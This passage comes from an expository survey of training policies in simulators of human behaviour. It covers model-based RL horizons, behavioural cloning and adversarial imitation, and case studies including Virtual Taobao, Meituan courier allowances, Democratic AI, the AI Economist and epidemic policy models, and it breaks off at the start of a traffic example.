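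2R_max × [γ^(k+1) × ε_π / (1 − γ)² + γ^k × ε_π / (1 − γ) + k × ε_m / (1 − γ)]

Here ε_π measures how much the new policy's choices differ from those in the records, and ε_m is the model's error under the new policy. The first two terms shrink as runs get longer, and the third grows. With γ = 0.9 and ε_π = 0.1, the best length is 22 steps if the model's error is 1% and 7 steps if it is 5%. If the error is above 10%, it is better by this formula not to use the model at all.

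The researchers chose the run length by experiment. On the hopping task, lengthening runs from one step to 15 during training worked best, but single-step runs kept much of the benefit. Runs of 200 steps were less useful, and runs of 500 were too inaccurate to learn from. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) adapts the length to the situation, based on an estimate of where the model is reliable.

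A program can learn about delayed effects from short runs, because it can link the estimated value of one state to that of the next. But the state must then include whatever builds up over time, as HeartSteps does with its "dosage" score. The runs must also begin near the situations that the new policy will create. If no user in the records has received daily reminders for a year, only a long run can reach that situation, and it would rely on hundreds of predictions that nobody has checked.

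**Mixing real and simulated data.** A policy can be trained on both real and simulated steps, so that the real ones help keep it tied to real behavior and the simulated ones fill in the gaps. MBPO uses as much as 95% simulated data. On the tasks where MBPO failed, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil report that adding any simulated data, even a small amount, made performance collapse.

Lin and Sun describe a more selective method. It lowers the estimated value of simulated states where real and simulated responses differ, and gives more weight to simulated steps that resemble real ones. This requires real data on the same kinds of action. The program could learn to discount the simulator's predictions for three reminders a week, but it can't check the predictions for five or seven until some real users receive that many.

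## Simulators that copy recorded behaviour

The training loop depends on its second step, in which the designer fits a model of how people respond. With enough records, the designer can treat each person as having a policy. The user's policy maps a situation, including the app's reminder, to a response, such as doing a lesson, ignoring the message or turning reminders off. A copy of the user's policy can then stand in for real users while the designer trains the app's policy.

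### Behavioural cloning

The simplest method is *behavioural cloning*, in which a model learns to imitate recorded choices. Each record pairs a situation a person faced with their response. The model gives a probability to every possible response, and training raises the probability of the one in the record. The usual measure of error is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual response. The error is about 0.4 when p is 70% and 2.3 when p is 10%, so confident mistakes add the most to the error.

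A clone trained this way may predict the next response very well, but errors can build up when a simulator uses it to produce long sequences, because each prediction starts from the situation the previous one created. Suppose that users who practised yesterday practise again today 95% of the time, and that users who missed a day practise 30% of the time. Over a long period they practise on about 86% of days. If the clone gets the 30% right but predicts 97% instead of 95%, its simulated users will practise on about 91% of days, so an error of two percentage points in one prediction becomes an error of about five points in the long-run rate.

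The clone can also drift into situations that are missing from its data. If no real user has had a streak longer than 60 days, a clone that practises slightly too often will eventually reach 100, where it still produces probabilities but has no recorded behaviour to base them on. *Virtual-Taobao* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2018) describes another problem, specific to platforms. The records show how customers behaved under one platform policy, but the simulator is meant to train a different one.

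### Adversarial imitation

Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced a remedy for the drift in 2016. *Adversarial imitation* judges a clone by the histories it produces, not only by its next response in a recorded situation. It works as follows:

1. Run the clone in the simulator to produce artificial histories.
2. Train a second model, the discriminator, to tell steps in those histories from steps in the real records.
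3. Train the clone by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for steps that the discriminator classes as real.
4. Repeat until the discriminator can do no better than guess.

If a kind of step makes up a share p of the real data and q of the artificial data, the best possible discriminator assigns a probability of p / (p + q) that such a step is real. Suppose that "turned reminders off after a missed day" makes up 3% of real steps and 1% of artificial ones. The discriminator then assigns a probability of 75%, so the clone earns a high reward for this step and learns to take it more often. Once the shares match, every kind of step gets 50%. A clone that practises slightly too often would produce too many long streaks, which the discriminator could detect even though each day's prediction was nearly right.

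The discriminator can still compare simulated users only with the old records. It can detect when a simulated user behaves unlike anyone in them, but it cannot predict how a real user would respond to a reminder the app has never sent.

### Virtual Taobao

When a customer searches Taobao, one of the largest online shopping platforms, its search engine ranks the matching goods and shows a page of them. The customer then buys something, turns to the next page or leaves. Shi and colleagues, some of whom worked for Taobao's owner Alibaba, wanted to train the ranking policy by reinforcement learning without experimenting on customers throughout training.

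They first had the engine choose its actions at random for one group of real customers and collected about 400 million records. Each action is a list of numbers that determines the ranking. Because these numbers were random, the records covered many different rankings and had no hidden confounding.

The simulator had to generate customers as well as their responses. Shi and colleagues trained a generator of customers and their searches against a discriminator, but found that the standard method mostly produced the most common types of customer. They added one term that rewarded variety and another that penalised differences from the real mix. In a sample of a million generated customers, the proportions by search category and spending power were close to the real ones.

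They then used adversarial imitation to learn the customers' policy and the platform's policy together. Learning only the customers' policy would have tied the simulated customers to a fixed engine. Because both policies changed during training, the simulated customers had to respond plausibly to a range of engine behaviour.

Even so, the simulator was less accurate when a new policy differed a lot from the old one, which left it open to model exploitation. The team therefore reduced the reward for unusually large actions:

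adjusted reward = reward / (1 + ρ × max(size of action − μ, 0))

With ρ set to 1 and μ to 0.01, the penalty halved the value of a purchase that followed an action of size 1.01. Most of the recorded actions were small, so an action's size was a rough measure of how unfamiliar it was. In live tests, the policy trained with this penalty led to more sales than one trained without it.

The main live test compared the policy trained in simulation with two supervised policies based on the same records. One copied the engine's actions on pages where customers had bought something, and the other also moved away from actions on pages where they had not. The share of pages that led to a purchase was 0.101 for the policy trained in simulation, against 0.096 and 0.098 for the two baselines, which is a relative gain of about 5% and 3%. By the usual sample-size rule, detecting the smaller difference takes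 roughly 160,000 pages per group, or somewhat more because one customer's pages resemble each other, and Taobao has far more traffic than that. The result therefore shows that a policy trained on cloned customers can work on real ones, though not how it compares with Taobao's own ranking system.

Shi and colleagues also compared adversarial imitation with plain cloning. They built one simulator with each method from a single day's records, trained a search policy in each, and tested both policies in further simulators built from records taken a day, a week and a month later. The policy trained in the cloned simulator got worse faster, and after a month it did worse than random ranking. The test involved no live customers, however, and the team built the later simulators by adversarial imitation, which may have favoured the policy trained that way.

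The simulated customers also had very little memory. They responded to their own features, the engine's action and the page number, and when a search ended the simulator drew a new customer. In a student project, *Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Gu and colleagues (2020) criticise Virtual Taobao because the engine's actions do not affect what the user does in the next round. The simulator could help improve the results of one search, but it could not show whether months of slightly pushy rankings drive customers away.

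### Couriers, drivers and playlists

Taobao could randomise its engine before building the simulator, but the Chinese delivery platform Meituan had records of actions its managers had chosen. In *Adversarial Counterfactual Environment Model Learning*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2022) worked with Meituan on the allowances it pays couriers to work at particular times. Managers raised the allowance when couriers were scarce, so high allowances appeared in the records alongside low supply. A simulator trained to copy these records learned that raising the allowance reduces supply, when in fact it increases it.

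An example shows why a model can't easily recover from this, adapted from the paper's illustration of a controller pushing a ball towards a line. Suppose an area needs 100 couriers, managers add 1 yuan to the allowance for every 15 couriers missing, and each extra yuan attracts one more courier.

| Couriers at the start | Allowance | Couriers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | 1 yuan | 86 |
| 70 | 2 yuan | 72 |
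| 55 | 3 yuan | 58 |

The true rule is "couriers at the start plus allowance". But "100 minus 14 times the allowance" fits every row equally well, and under that rule each extra yuan reduces the number of couriers by 14. Recording the number of couriers at the start doesn't help distinguish the two rules, because that number always changes with the allowance. Meituan's standard model made this kind of mistake. It fitted the records well but predicted that higher allowances would reduce supply, so the best policy in that simulator would have been to abolish them.

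This is another form of hidden confounding. The model had the information that the managers used, but the managers followed it so consistently that their records rarely showed two different allowances in the same situation. The only useful evidence comes from occasions when they departed from their habit. Chen and colleagues' method gives more weight to records of those occasions. In principle, it trains the model against an adversary that searches for the policy whose results the model predicts worst. Nobody can collect real data under that policy, so in practice the method uses discriminators to find where the model's artificial data differ from the records, and gives the real records there more weight. In synthetic tests where the recorded actions departed only rarely and slightly from a fixed pattern, this method got the direction of the effect right, while most others got it wrong. If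 there were no departures at all, as in the table, this method would also lack the evidence it needs.

The corrected model predicted that higher allowances would increase supply. On some records from randomised trials, it ranked the effects of allowances sensibly, while the standard model failed. Chen and colleagues then deployed a policy based on the corrected model in six cities, where it raised the share of orders that couriers took within five minutes by between 0.14 and 1.63 percentage points. These gains are modest, but a policy based on the standard model would probably have caused a shortage. The team recognised the standard model's mistake only because everyone knows which way pay ought to affect supply, whereas designers often don't know which of two messages will annoy users more.

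Similar work at the ride-hailing company Didi Chuxing was about which incentive programmes to offer drivers. *Environment Reconstruction with Hidden Confounders for Reinforcement Learning based Recommendation* (2019) compares policies trained in four simulators, including a plain clone, an adversarial simulator, and an adversarial simulator that also models an unrecorded influence on both the company and its drivers. The policy trained with the unrecorded influence did better than the one from the ordinary adversarial simulator when both were tested in simulators built from separate test data. A simulator can account for an unrecorded cause in this way, but its designers have to assume how that cause works.

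Spotify had better data but a less impressive result. In *Automatic Music Playlist Generation via Simulation-based Reinforcement Learning*, Tomasi, Cauteruccio and colleagues (2023) built simulated listeners from sessions in which the service had shuffled songs at random, then trained a program to make playlists for them. There are about 10⁸⁹ ways to choose and order 30 songs from a pool of 1,000, so no service could try them all on people. The program chose one song at a time, and its reward was the probability that the simulated listener would finish the song.

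The researchers made two kinds of clone. The more accurate kind used a listener's responses to earlier songs to predict the next response, but they found it much harder to train a policy against. They therefore trained the playlist program on the simpler kind, which predicted the response to each song separately. The order of the songs makes no difference to that clone's predictions, so sorting songs by predicted completion gives the best possible playlist, without the sequence planning that reinforcement learning was meant to provide.

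In a week-long live test with 2 million users, the program performed about as well as simple sorting, as this reasoning predicts. Users completed 10% more songs per session with it than with Spotify's existing system, but the interval ran from a 27% fall to a 47% rise, so the test couldn't establish which was better. The more accurate clone had put the four test policies in roughly the right order before the launch, which is encouraging. But one of the four was a random shuffle, and a simulator that can rank a shuffle below a personalised list may still be unable to tell two good policies apart.

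### Democratic AI

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind used clones to design a rule for sharing money. They had groups of four people play an investment game over the internet for real payments. In each of ten rounds, one player, the "head", received 10 coins, and the other three received 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 each, depending on the group. Every player decided how many coins to put into a common fund, which grew by 60%. A redistribution rule, or *mechanism*, then divided the fund among the players.

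The researchers compared their learned mechanism with three rules that correspond to familiar political positions. If the head player puts in 5 of 10 coins and the others each put in both of their coins, the fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6, and the rules divide it as follows.

| Rule | Basis for payment | Head player gets | Each other player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
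| Libertarian | Coins put in | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of own coins put in | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Each rule has a weakness. With equal shares, a player gets back only 0.4 of each coin they contribute, so people gradually stop contributing. The libertarian rule rewards contributions but preserves the initial inequality. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the head player in the example loses half of the 5 coins. Real head players contributed little under this rule when the others were much poorer.

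The researchers trained their clones on games from roughly 4,000 pilot participants, who had played under many mechanisms and starting amounts. Each round, the clone received every player's coins, contribution and payout, and predicted how many coins one player would contribute next. The network had a memory, so it could also use information from all earlier rounds. It was small and took less than six hours to train on ordinary hardware.

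The simulated players also had to vote. In the pilot games, the best predictor of a person's vote was the payout they had received as a multiple of their own coins, so the researchers used

probability of voting for A = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.4 × d))

where d is how much higher this total was under mechanism A than under mechanism B. A player whose total was higher by one round's coins would vote for A about 80% of the time.

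The learning program then searched for the mechanism that would win the most simulated votes. The preprint *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022) reports 4,809 recorded games in the training data and 10,000 rounds of updates, each with 512 games under the mechanism in training. The program therefore trained on about 5 million simulated games, more than a thousand for every recorded one. During training it produced payouts unlike any in the records, so the clones had to extrapolate.

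New groups of real people then played one game under the learned mechanism and another under a rival, and voted for the one they wanted to play again. The learned mechanism won 66.2% of the votes against the strict egalitarian mechanism, 60.8% against the libertarian one and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian one. Simulations with the clones had predicted that the liberal egalitarian mechanism would be the hardest to beat. In the most unequal groups, where one player had 10 coins and the others had 2 or 4 each, the learned mechanism won 47.4% of the votes against it, which was not reliably different from an even split.

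The winning rule mostly paid people according to the fraction of their coins they put in, but gave almost nothing to anyone who put in less than about half. Koster and colleagues also trained 61 former players to redistribute the fund and paid them £2 for every vote they won. New players preferred the learned rule to the former players' redistribution by 62.4% to 37.6%.

### Cloned players against self-interested ones

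These results don't prove that the human data were necessary. Perhaps any reasonable simulated players would have led to a good mechanism. Koster and colleagues tested this by training a second mechanism in the same way, but with players that tried to maximise their own earnings in place of the clones. Each of these "rational" players starts with a random generosity g and contributes

coins put in = own coins / (1 + e^(−g))

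After every round, each of these players works out how its earnings would have changed with a slightly higher or lower g, assuming nobody else changed, and moves g in the profitable direction. Some adjust quickly and others slowly. They vote by the same formula as the clones, so the two sets of simulated players differ only in how they decide what to contribute.

When 736 real people played under both mechanisms, 57.2% voted for the one trained on human data over the one trained on rational players. The rational-player mechanism had learned to pay mainly the three poorer players, who hold three of the four votes. Real head players quickly stopped contributing in response. In a group with 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins, the head player holds 10 of the 16, so the fund lost most of its potential income and everybody did worse, including the three players the mechanism had favoured.

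In groups where everyone started with 10 coins, however, the mechanism trained on human data got only 71 of 148 votes (47.9%), and the two mechanisms behaved almost identically. Excluding these groups, its share of the vote was about 59.5%. Self-interested players were therefore an adequate substitute for people only when everyone started with the same amount.

This is some of the best evidence that copying people can be worthwhile, because real people with money at stake made the final judgment and the rest of the procedure was the same. But it tests only one model of self-interest, in which players look one round ahead and ignore how others will react. Simulating more far-sighted self-interested players might have produced a better mechanism. The voting formula also came from human data in both cases, so a designer with no data might have done worse than 42.8%.

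### The common-pool study

In the investment game, every round started with fresh coins. A later study, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), used a resource that players can exhaust. A manager allocates up to 200 units from a common pool among four players. Each player keeps some and returns the rest, and the returned units grow by 40% before they go back into the pool. The pool can't exceed 200 units, and if it reaches zero the game is effectively over. To keep the pool steady, players must return 1/1.4 of what they receive, or about 71%. A group that did this with a full pool could keep about 57 units every round indefinitely.

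The researchers compared rules of the form

allocation = w × (equal share of the pool) + (1 − w) × (share in proportion to what the player last returned)

With w = 1, everyone gets the same amount, so people return too little and the pool usually collapses. With w = 0, a player who returns nothing in one round gets nothing in the next, so they have nothing to return and stay excluded for the rest of the game. No game under this proportional rule still had all four players active after 40 rounds.

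Koster and colleagues trained clones to imitate the players in several hundred games with randomly chosen values of w, then trained a manager to maximise the total that the clones kept. In the first test on new people, 160 groups of four played 40 rounds, with 40 groups under the trained manager and 40 under each of three fixed rules. The trained manager's groups kept about 150% more than those under the best fixed rule, the proportional one. The amounts were also more equal across players, with a Gini coefficient of just over 0.2 compared with just under 0.4 (0 means everyone has the same, and values near 1 mean one person has almost everything). About a third of the trained manager's games still collapsed before the end.

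The trained manager divided the pool fairly evenly when it was full and became stricter when it was low. When players returned nothing, it typically excluded them for one to five rounds and then made them a generous offer. This avoided the permanent exclusion that occurred under the proportional rule, without letting people take from the pool and give nothing back.

The clones matched the real players closely. Under all four managers, the two groups had overlapping distributions of earnings, inequality, active players and the round in which the pool ran out. This was true even for the trained manager, which didn't exist when the researchers collected the clones' data. Matching behaviour under a new manager is a much harder test than predicting the next move in a familiar game, and the clones' success at it explains why the policy transferred so well.

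Koster and colleagues then tried to express what the manager had learned as a rule that people could understand. They let w depend on the size of the pool R and used the clones to choose among a family of formulas. The best was

w = (R / 200)²²

With a full pool, this rule gives everyone an equal share. At 190 units, w is about 0.32, at 180 it is about 0.10, and at 150 it is practically zero, which makes the rule proportional. In a second experiment, groups under this rule earned about as much as groups under the trained manager, and their earnings were more equal. The researchers then retrained the manager on clones built from data that included 453 more groups. Players earned more under the retrained manager than under the simple rule, but their earnings were again less equal.

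Players clearly preferred the simple rule. They found it fairer and easier to understand, and would rather have played with it again. The comparison was slightly uneven, because the researchers explained how the simple rule worked but told players only the trained manager's objective. The result still matters to designers, because the manager maximised total earnings, as it was trained to, but players cared about other things as well. The most useful thing to come from the simulator may have been the idea for a simpler policy.

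A policy that works on beginners might fail once people understand it. To check this, the researchers had 80 new groups play three games in a row, under either the retrained manager or the proportional rule. Earnings rose from the first game to the third under the manager and fell under the proportional rule, though players had only about 80 rounds to find a way to exploit the manager.

### What made the clones reliable

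The clones in these studies had few choices to copy. A shopper on Taobao could buy, turn the page or leave, and a player could choose only a number of coins. Neither could complain to a newspaper, warn a friend or open a second account. A clone can predict every recorded choice accurately and still miss important responses if real users have options that it lacks.

Variety in the records probably mattered even more. Taobao randomised its engine, Spotify shuffled its songs, and DeepMind ran its pilot games under many mechanisms. Meituan's managers followed consistent habits, so its ordinary records had little variety. Cloning still requires exploration on people, since every randomly ranked page that Taobao showed was a real step with a user. But this exploration happens in one early batch, and the designer can reuse the records for any number of simulated policies.

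All the checked predictions also covered short periods: a search, a listening session, or a game of at most 40 rounds. The common-pool clones predicted that games under the trained manager would last 271 rounds on average if allowed to continue, with an enormous spread, but no real group has played for that long. In simulated robot tasks, Chen and colleagues found that errors built up so much over 1,000 steps that no model, including their own, produced a reasonable policy, and they had to shorten the runs to between 10 and 40 steps. If each reminder sent to a user counts as a step, daily reminders pass 40 steps in less than six weeks.

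The improvement depended heavily on what the policy was compared with. In the common-pool game, the trained manager earned 2.5 times as much as the best fixed rule, but the fixed rules were simple, untuned formulas. Meituan's policy was measured against the decisions of experienced managers and gained at most 1.63 points. Spotify's was measured against a mature recommendation system and produced no measurable gain. A company with a well-developed service should expect results closer to Meituan's and Spotify's than to those from the games.

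Behaviour is also harder to clone in larger groups. Each game had four players, so one clone could take in everything the others did. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) extends the common-pool problem to networks in which people belong to many overlapping pools, but it replaces the clones with agents that follow a fixed formula, and the resulting policy hasn't been tested on people. Records of whole networks under varied policies are scarce because each network produces only one history at a time.

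*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews attempts to use the same learning methods for auctions and taxes. A simulator can't copy people's responses to a policy that has never been tried, such as a new kind of tax, because there are no records of them. Projects such as the AI Economist, which designs taxes in a simulated economy, instead use agents that work out for themselves how to respond.

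## Simulators built from self-interested or rule-following agents

A designer who has no records to copy can build the simulated people from assumptions. An *agent-based model* contains many such people, called agents, and calculates what each does at every step. *Large Population Models* (Chopra, 2025) describes the usual structure. Each agent has a state, such as its age, savings or health. At every step, it receives something from the agents around it, such as an infection or an offer to buy, makes a decision, and moves to a new state. The designer combines the states to get a result for the whole population, such as the unemployment rate.

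The agents can follow rules the designer has written, or learn by trial and error to maximise a goal the designer has chosen. Both kinds of simulator produce a response to any policy, including one that no government or company has tried. But the response follows from the designer's assumptions and can be very sensitive to them.

Suppose the designer of the reminder service writes a rule for simulated users. Each reminder adds 1 to a user's annoyance, annoyance halves overnight, and the user turns reminders off once it passes 1.9. With a reminder every other day, annoyance never rises above about 1.33, so nobody turns them off. With a reminder every day, it climbs to 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.88 and then 1.94, so everybody turns them off on the fifth day. If the limit is 2.1, nobody turns them off, because daily reminders can't push annoyance above 2. Records from a service that has only sent reminders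 every other day fit both limits.

In *Policy-Focused Agent-Based Modeling Using RL Behavioral Models*, Osoba, Vardavas and colleagues (2020) give this sensitivity as a reason to replace written rules with learning. The designer specifies what an agent can observe, what it can do and what it values, and the agent learns how to behave. For example, a simulated user might gain 1 point from a lesson and lose 0.1 from an interruption, and learn when to leave reminders on. The designer then has to guess the penalty for an interruption instead of the limit.

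Learning agents also adapt to one another, which may not prepare them for real people. Osoba and colleagues tested this with a game in which 301 agents each decide whether to go to a bar, and those in the smaller group do better. One agent learned, and the other 300 followed written strategies. After training, the learner picked the smaller group every time, but it often chose wrongly when the researchers replaced the other 300 with a new random set following the same type of strategy.

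### The AI Economist

The best-known simulator of learning agents is a small economy for designing income taxes. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020), in *The AI Economist*, put four simulated workers on a map where they could gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for money. The workers differed in skill, so the same house earned one worker 11.3 coins and another 22.2. Each worker learned to maximise

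(C^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) − L

where C is the worker's coins after tax, L is the labour the worker has done, and η is a positive number that makes each extra coin worth less than the last. Nobody told the workers to specialise, but the less skilled ones learned to sell materials and the most skilled one learned to buy them and build.

A second program, the planner, set the tax rates for seven income brackets at the start of each of ten tax periods. At the end of each period, the simulator divided the revenue equally among the workers. The planner learned to maximise productivity, which is the total number of coins, multiplied by equality. Equality is based on the Gini coefficient and runs from 0, when one worker has all the coins, to 1, when all workers have the same number.

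This measure gives equality a lot of weight. If four workers have 10, 10, 10 and 70 coins, equality is 0.4 and the product of equality and total coins is 40. A tax that left them with 15, 15, 15 and 45 would reduce the total to 90 but raise the product to 60. Even a tax that destroyed 59 of the 100 coins and divided the rest equally would count as a slight improvement, with a product of 41.

Training was unstable because the workers and the planner learned at the same time. A change in the tax altered which work paid, and the workers' response then altered which tax was best. Early in training, when the planner still chose rates almost at random, workers could learn from heavy taxes that no work was worthwhile. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the workers without taxes first, then raised the maximum rate gradually from 10% to 100%. They also rewarded the planner for keeping some randomness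 in its choices, so that the workers experienced many different taxes.

They compared the result with no tax, with the US federal rates of 2018, and with a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. The Saez formula sets the tax rate on an extra coin of income at

(1 − G) / (1 − G + α × e)

G is the weight that society gives to people above that income, α depends on how many people earn about that much compared with how many earn more, and e, the elasticity, measures how strongly income responds to tax. The learned tax scored 16% higher on equality times productivity than the formula, which was the best of the three alternatives. Compared with no tax, the learned tax raised equality by 47% and reduced productivity by 11%.

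The size of the gain depends partly on how well the researchers tuned the formula. With G = 0.2 and α = 2, an elasticity of 0.87 gives a tax rate of 31%, while an elasticity of 3 gives 12%. In the 2020 study, Zheng and colleagues estimated the elasticity from the workers' incomes. For a later version, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) found in *The AI Economist* that such an estimate came to about 0.87 but that the formula worked best with about 3. They used the best value, and the learned tax then beat the formula by 12% with four workers and 8.6% with ten.

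The later study also shows that the formula fell short because it assumes workers do not affect one another, which was not true in the simulated economy. When the planner raised the rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins, the most skilled worker bought less wood and stone from the two least skilled workers. They became poorer, although both earned far less than 204 coins.

### The test with human players

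Zheng and colleagues then had groups of four people in the United States play the game online for real money. The researchers had to change the game considerably to make it playable.

| | Simulated workers | Human players |
|---|---|---|
| Trading | Allowed | Removed, because no interface was usable enough |
| Actions that cost labour | Moving, gathering, trading, building | Building only |
| Labour to build a house | 10 units | 15 units |
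| Learned tax | Reset by the planner every period | One fixed schedule |
| Income brackets | Based on US brackets | A third as high |
| Length of a game | 1,000 steps | 3,000 steps, in five minutes |

The researchers lowered the brackets because people earned less than the simulated workers and would otherwise never have reached the upper ones. They chose the fixed schedule, which they called "Camelback" after its shape, from several that had done well in simulation. The screen also showed players how many more houses they could profitably build.

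In the first set of games, the learned tax did about as well as the Saez formula on equality times productivity. Its only statistically significant advantage was over having no tax. There were only 51 games, or roughly 13 for each tax system, and productivity varied widely from game to game, so a difference of 16% could have gone undetected. In a second set of 60 games, the learned tax beat all three alternatives on another measure, which adds up the players' welfare and gives more weight to those with less money. However, the planner had been trained to maximize the first measure.

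In the simulation, part of the learned tax's advantage came from the most skilled worker buying more materials from the others, which moved money to poorer workers. The experiment with human players could not test this explanation because it removed trading. Human players also blocked others' access to wood and stone or trapped them in corners, which the simulated workers had not learned to do.

### Critics and replies

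Brookings' *Can AI model economic choices?* objects that a game about wood and houses leaves out nearly everything that affects real decisions about work, including childcare, education and the housing market. It also objects that the simulated workers are "preternaturally rational", whereas human players often did worse, even with on-screen help. A more detailed simulated economy would address only the first objection. In Democratic AI's comparison, people preferred a mechanism trained on human data to one trained on self-interested players, which suggests that the second objection matters in practice.

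The learned taxes also look implausible, with rates that few governments would consider. Tacchetti and colleagues, one of whom worked on the AI Economist, point out that the original planner took more than 50% of each extra coin at every income level, and up to 80% at lower incomes. Poorer workers were still better off because the simulator returned the revenue in equal shares, but a government that spent the money differently would get a very different result from the same rates.

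Zheng and colleagues reply that rational agents are a useful benchmark, and that such agents suit taxation better than most subjects because the stakes are high and people face the same decision every year. They also present learning agents as an answer to the Lucas critique, the objection that past behaviour is a poor guide once a policy changes. They have never recommended their tax rates for real use. Marginal Revolution's *A Real World AI Economist?* (2020), a sceptical blog post, quotes the team's conditions for a usable system, which include calibrating it to real data and testing it on people as far as possible. The simulated economy in the 2022 version still had little grounding in real data.

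The planner also learned quite different taxes when the researchers changed the map, the number of workers or the objective. In one map divided by water, the best rates depended on which workers started on the side with more resources. Zheng and colleagues see this as evidence that the method adapts to its setting, which is fair if the designer knows the setting. But a government that used a mistaken simulation of its economy could end up with the wrong tax. Repeating the training would not reveal the mistake, because repeated runs in the same economy produced similar taxes.

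Economists already have simulators that avoid some of these problems. According to Brookings, the main American tax models calculate what each household in a large set of anonymised tax returns would owe under a proposal, then adjust incomes using published estimates of how people respond. These models are fairly accurate for small changes to existing taxes, but large changes go beyond the available evidence. Learning agents would be most useful for simulating large changes, but that is also when they are hardest to check.

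### Forrester's cities and the limits to growth

Since long before reinforcement learning, people have argued about whether such models inform policy or restate their builders' assumptions. Around 1970, the electrical engineer Jay Forrester built computer models of cities and then of the whole world. These models tracked totals, such as the number of homes or the amount of pollution, and linked them with written rules instead of simulating individuals.

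*Limits to Simulated Growth* (Recht, 2026) retells Forrester's argument that policymakers always rely on some model, if only a vague one in their heads, and that a computer model at least makes its assumptions explicit, so others can examine and change them. Forrester argued that a computer model can also capture chains of effects that people overlook. In his city model, cheap housing attracted more newcomers than there were jobs, overcrowding drove away wealthier residents, and the city declined. He concluded that job programmes, training for the poorest, federal aid and low-cost housing were making American cities worse.

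Recht says a neutral observer might think the simulation matched Forrester's politics. That raises the question of what evidence supported the link between housing and migration, though it doesn't make the conclusion false. If people move to a city mainly for work, building cheap homes attracts far fewer newcomers and the decline may never begin. Forrester was right that a written assumption is easier to dispute than a hunch, but writing it down does not test it. A model with dozens of assumptions can produce a surprising result because one of them is wrong.

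Forrester's world model forecast a collapse by 2071 unless governments curbed population growth and the use of resources. A team led by Dennis Meadows developed the work into *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which sold 12 million copies. Recht writes that neither the global collapse nor the predictions about cities came true. That seems premature for the world model, since Forrester's date is still 45 years away, but a forecast that takes a century to check does little to help us decide whether to trust the model now.

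Recht also draws on the historian Kevin Baker, who argues that designers deliberately made such simulations engaging. A minister who can change a setting and watch a simulated city recover may trust the model without seeing any evidence that it is accurate.

### Calibration and rival models

*Calibration* means adjusting a model's unknown values until its output matches what happened. In a simple version, the designer draws thousands of sets of values at random, runs the simulator with each, and keeps the sets whose output comes close to the records. Chopra warns that several sets may fit the same data, partly because agent-based models involve chance and partly because the records show only some of what people do.

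For example, suppose each person infected in an epidemic infects two others over ten days. One model assumes ten contacts a day and a 2% chance of infection at each, which gives 10 × 0.02 × 10 = 2. Another assumes five contacts a day and a 4% chance, which also gives 2. Both models produce the same curve of cases, and both predict that halving the chance of infection with masks would halve the spread. But if the government limits everyone to five contacts a day, the first model predicts one new infection per case, so the epidemic stops growing, while the second predicts no change.

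A one-day survey of how many people each person meets would show which is right, but more case counts would not, however accurate.

Choosing between models that explain behaviour differently is harder. Suppose people stay at home more after a lockdown order. They may be obeying the order, or frightened by the deaths that prompted it. If governments have always acted when deaths were high, both explanations fit the records, but they predict different responses to a lockdown imposed early, before anyone is afraid. Meituan's records of courier allowances had the same defect. Tacchetti and colleagues note that goals are as hard to infer from behaviour as rules are. Someone who works 40 hours a week under every tax rate in the records might not care about tax, or might care but have a contract that allows no other hours. A large tax rise could lead the second person to quit but not the first.

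A careful designer therefore keeps all the versions that fit and runs the proposed policy in each. If the results agree, the choice of version doesn't matter for that policy. Any disagreement shows the designer what to measure next. This takes a lot of computing, but Chopra reports that new software calibrates a model of New York City's 8.4 million residents about 3,000 times faster than conventional methods, which makes it practical to try far more versions. As with randomised simulator parameters, though, the search covers only explanations that someone has thought to include.

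### A simulator for epidemic policy

During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments had to choose restrictions before they knew how people would react, and researchers have since tried to learn better policies from the records. Abdollahi, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *A Two-Stage Simulation Framework for Evaluating AI Policy Recommendations*, used data from 186 countries. Their program chose one of three lockdown levels and one of three travel-restriction levels each week. Its reward rose as infections and deaths fell and recoveries increased, with infections counting twice as much as deaths or recoveries.

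The researchers then simulated 100 weeks under the program's choices and under governments' actual choices. The program's total reward was about 12.5, compared with 9.5 for the governments. It almost always chose moderate travel restrictions, usually with a moderate lockdown, and never chose a strict lockdown. Governments imposed no restrictions in 57% of cases.

The forecast of better results has little evidence behind it. No country followed the program's policy, so the comparison is between two simulated histories. The reward doesn't penalize closing businesses or borders, so permanent moderate restrictions look better than they would to a government that has to pay for them. The program may also avoid strict lockdowns because governments tended to impose them when outbreaks were already severe, which could make them look less effective in the records. Abdollahi and colleagues acknowledge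 that the result holds only within their simplified model, and that governments had more options and more constraints than it includes.

For each country, the program received only the population and the numbers and growth rates of cases, recoveries and deaths. None of these shows how long people have lived under restrictions. According to Chopra, "pandemic fatigue" made people less willing to comply over time, and people who had used up their savings took more risks even when the disease was as dangerous as before. These changes in behavior made models' predictions diverge from what happened. In a simulator that left them out, people would respond to restrictions in the fiftieth week much as they did in the first.

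The AI Economist's developers also built a pandemic simulator that linked infections to unemployment. Tacchetti and colleagues report that it reproduced some real patterns, including governments starting with strict measures and gradually relaxing them. This shows that the simulator fits the past reasonably well, but rival models might fit it too. The project's paper, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), calls the work a proof of concept and does not endorse its policies for real use.

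### One hundred cars on a Tennessee motorway

Traffic is a social system in which simple assumptions about people work better. When one driver on a busy road brakes, the next often brakes a little harder, and the disturbance travels backwards until cars far behind come to a stop. A car that leaves a larger gap and keeps a steadier speed can absorb part of this wave, which saves fuel for its own driver and those behind.

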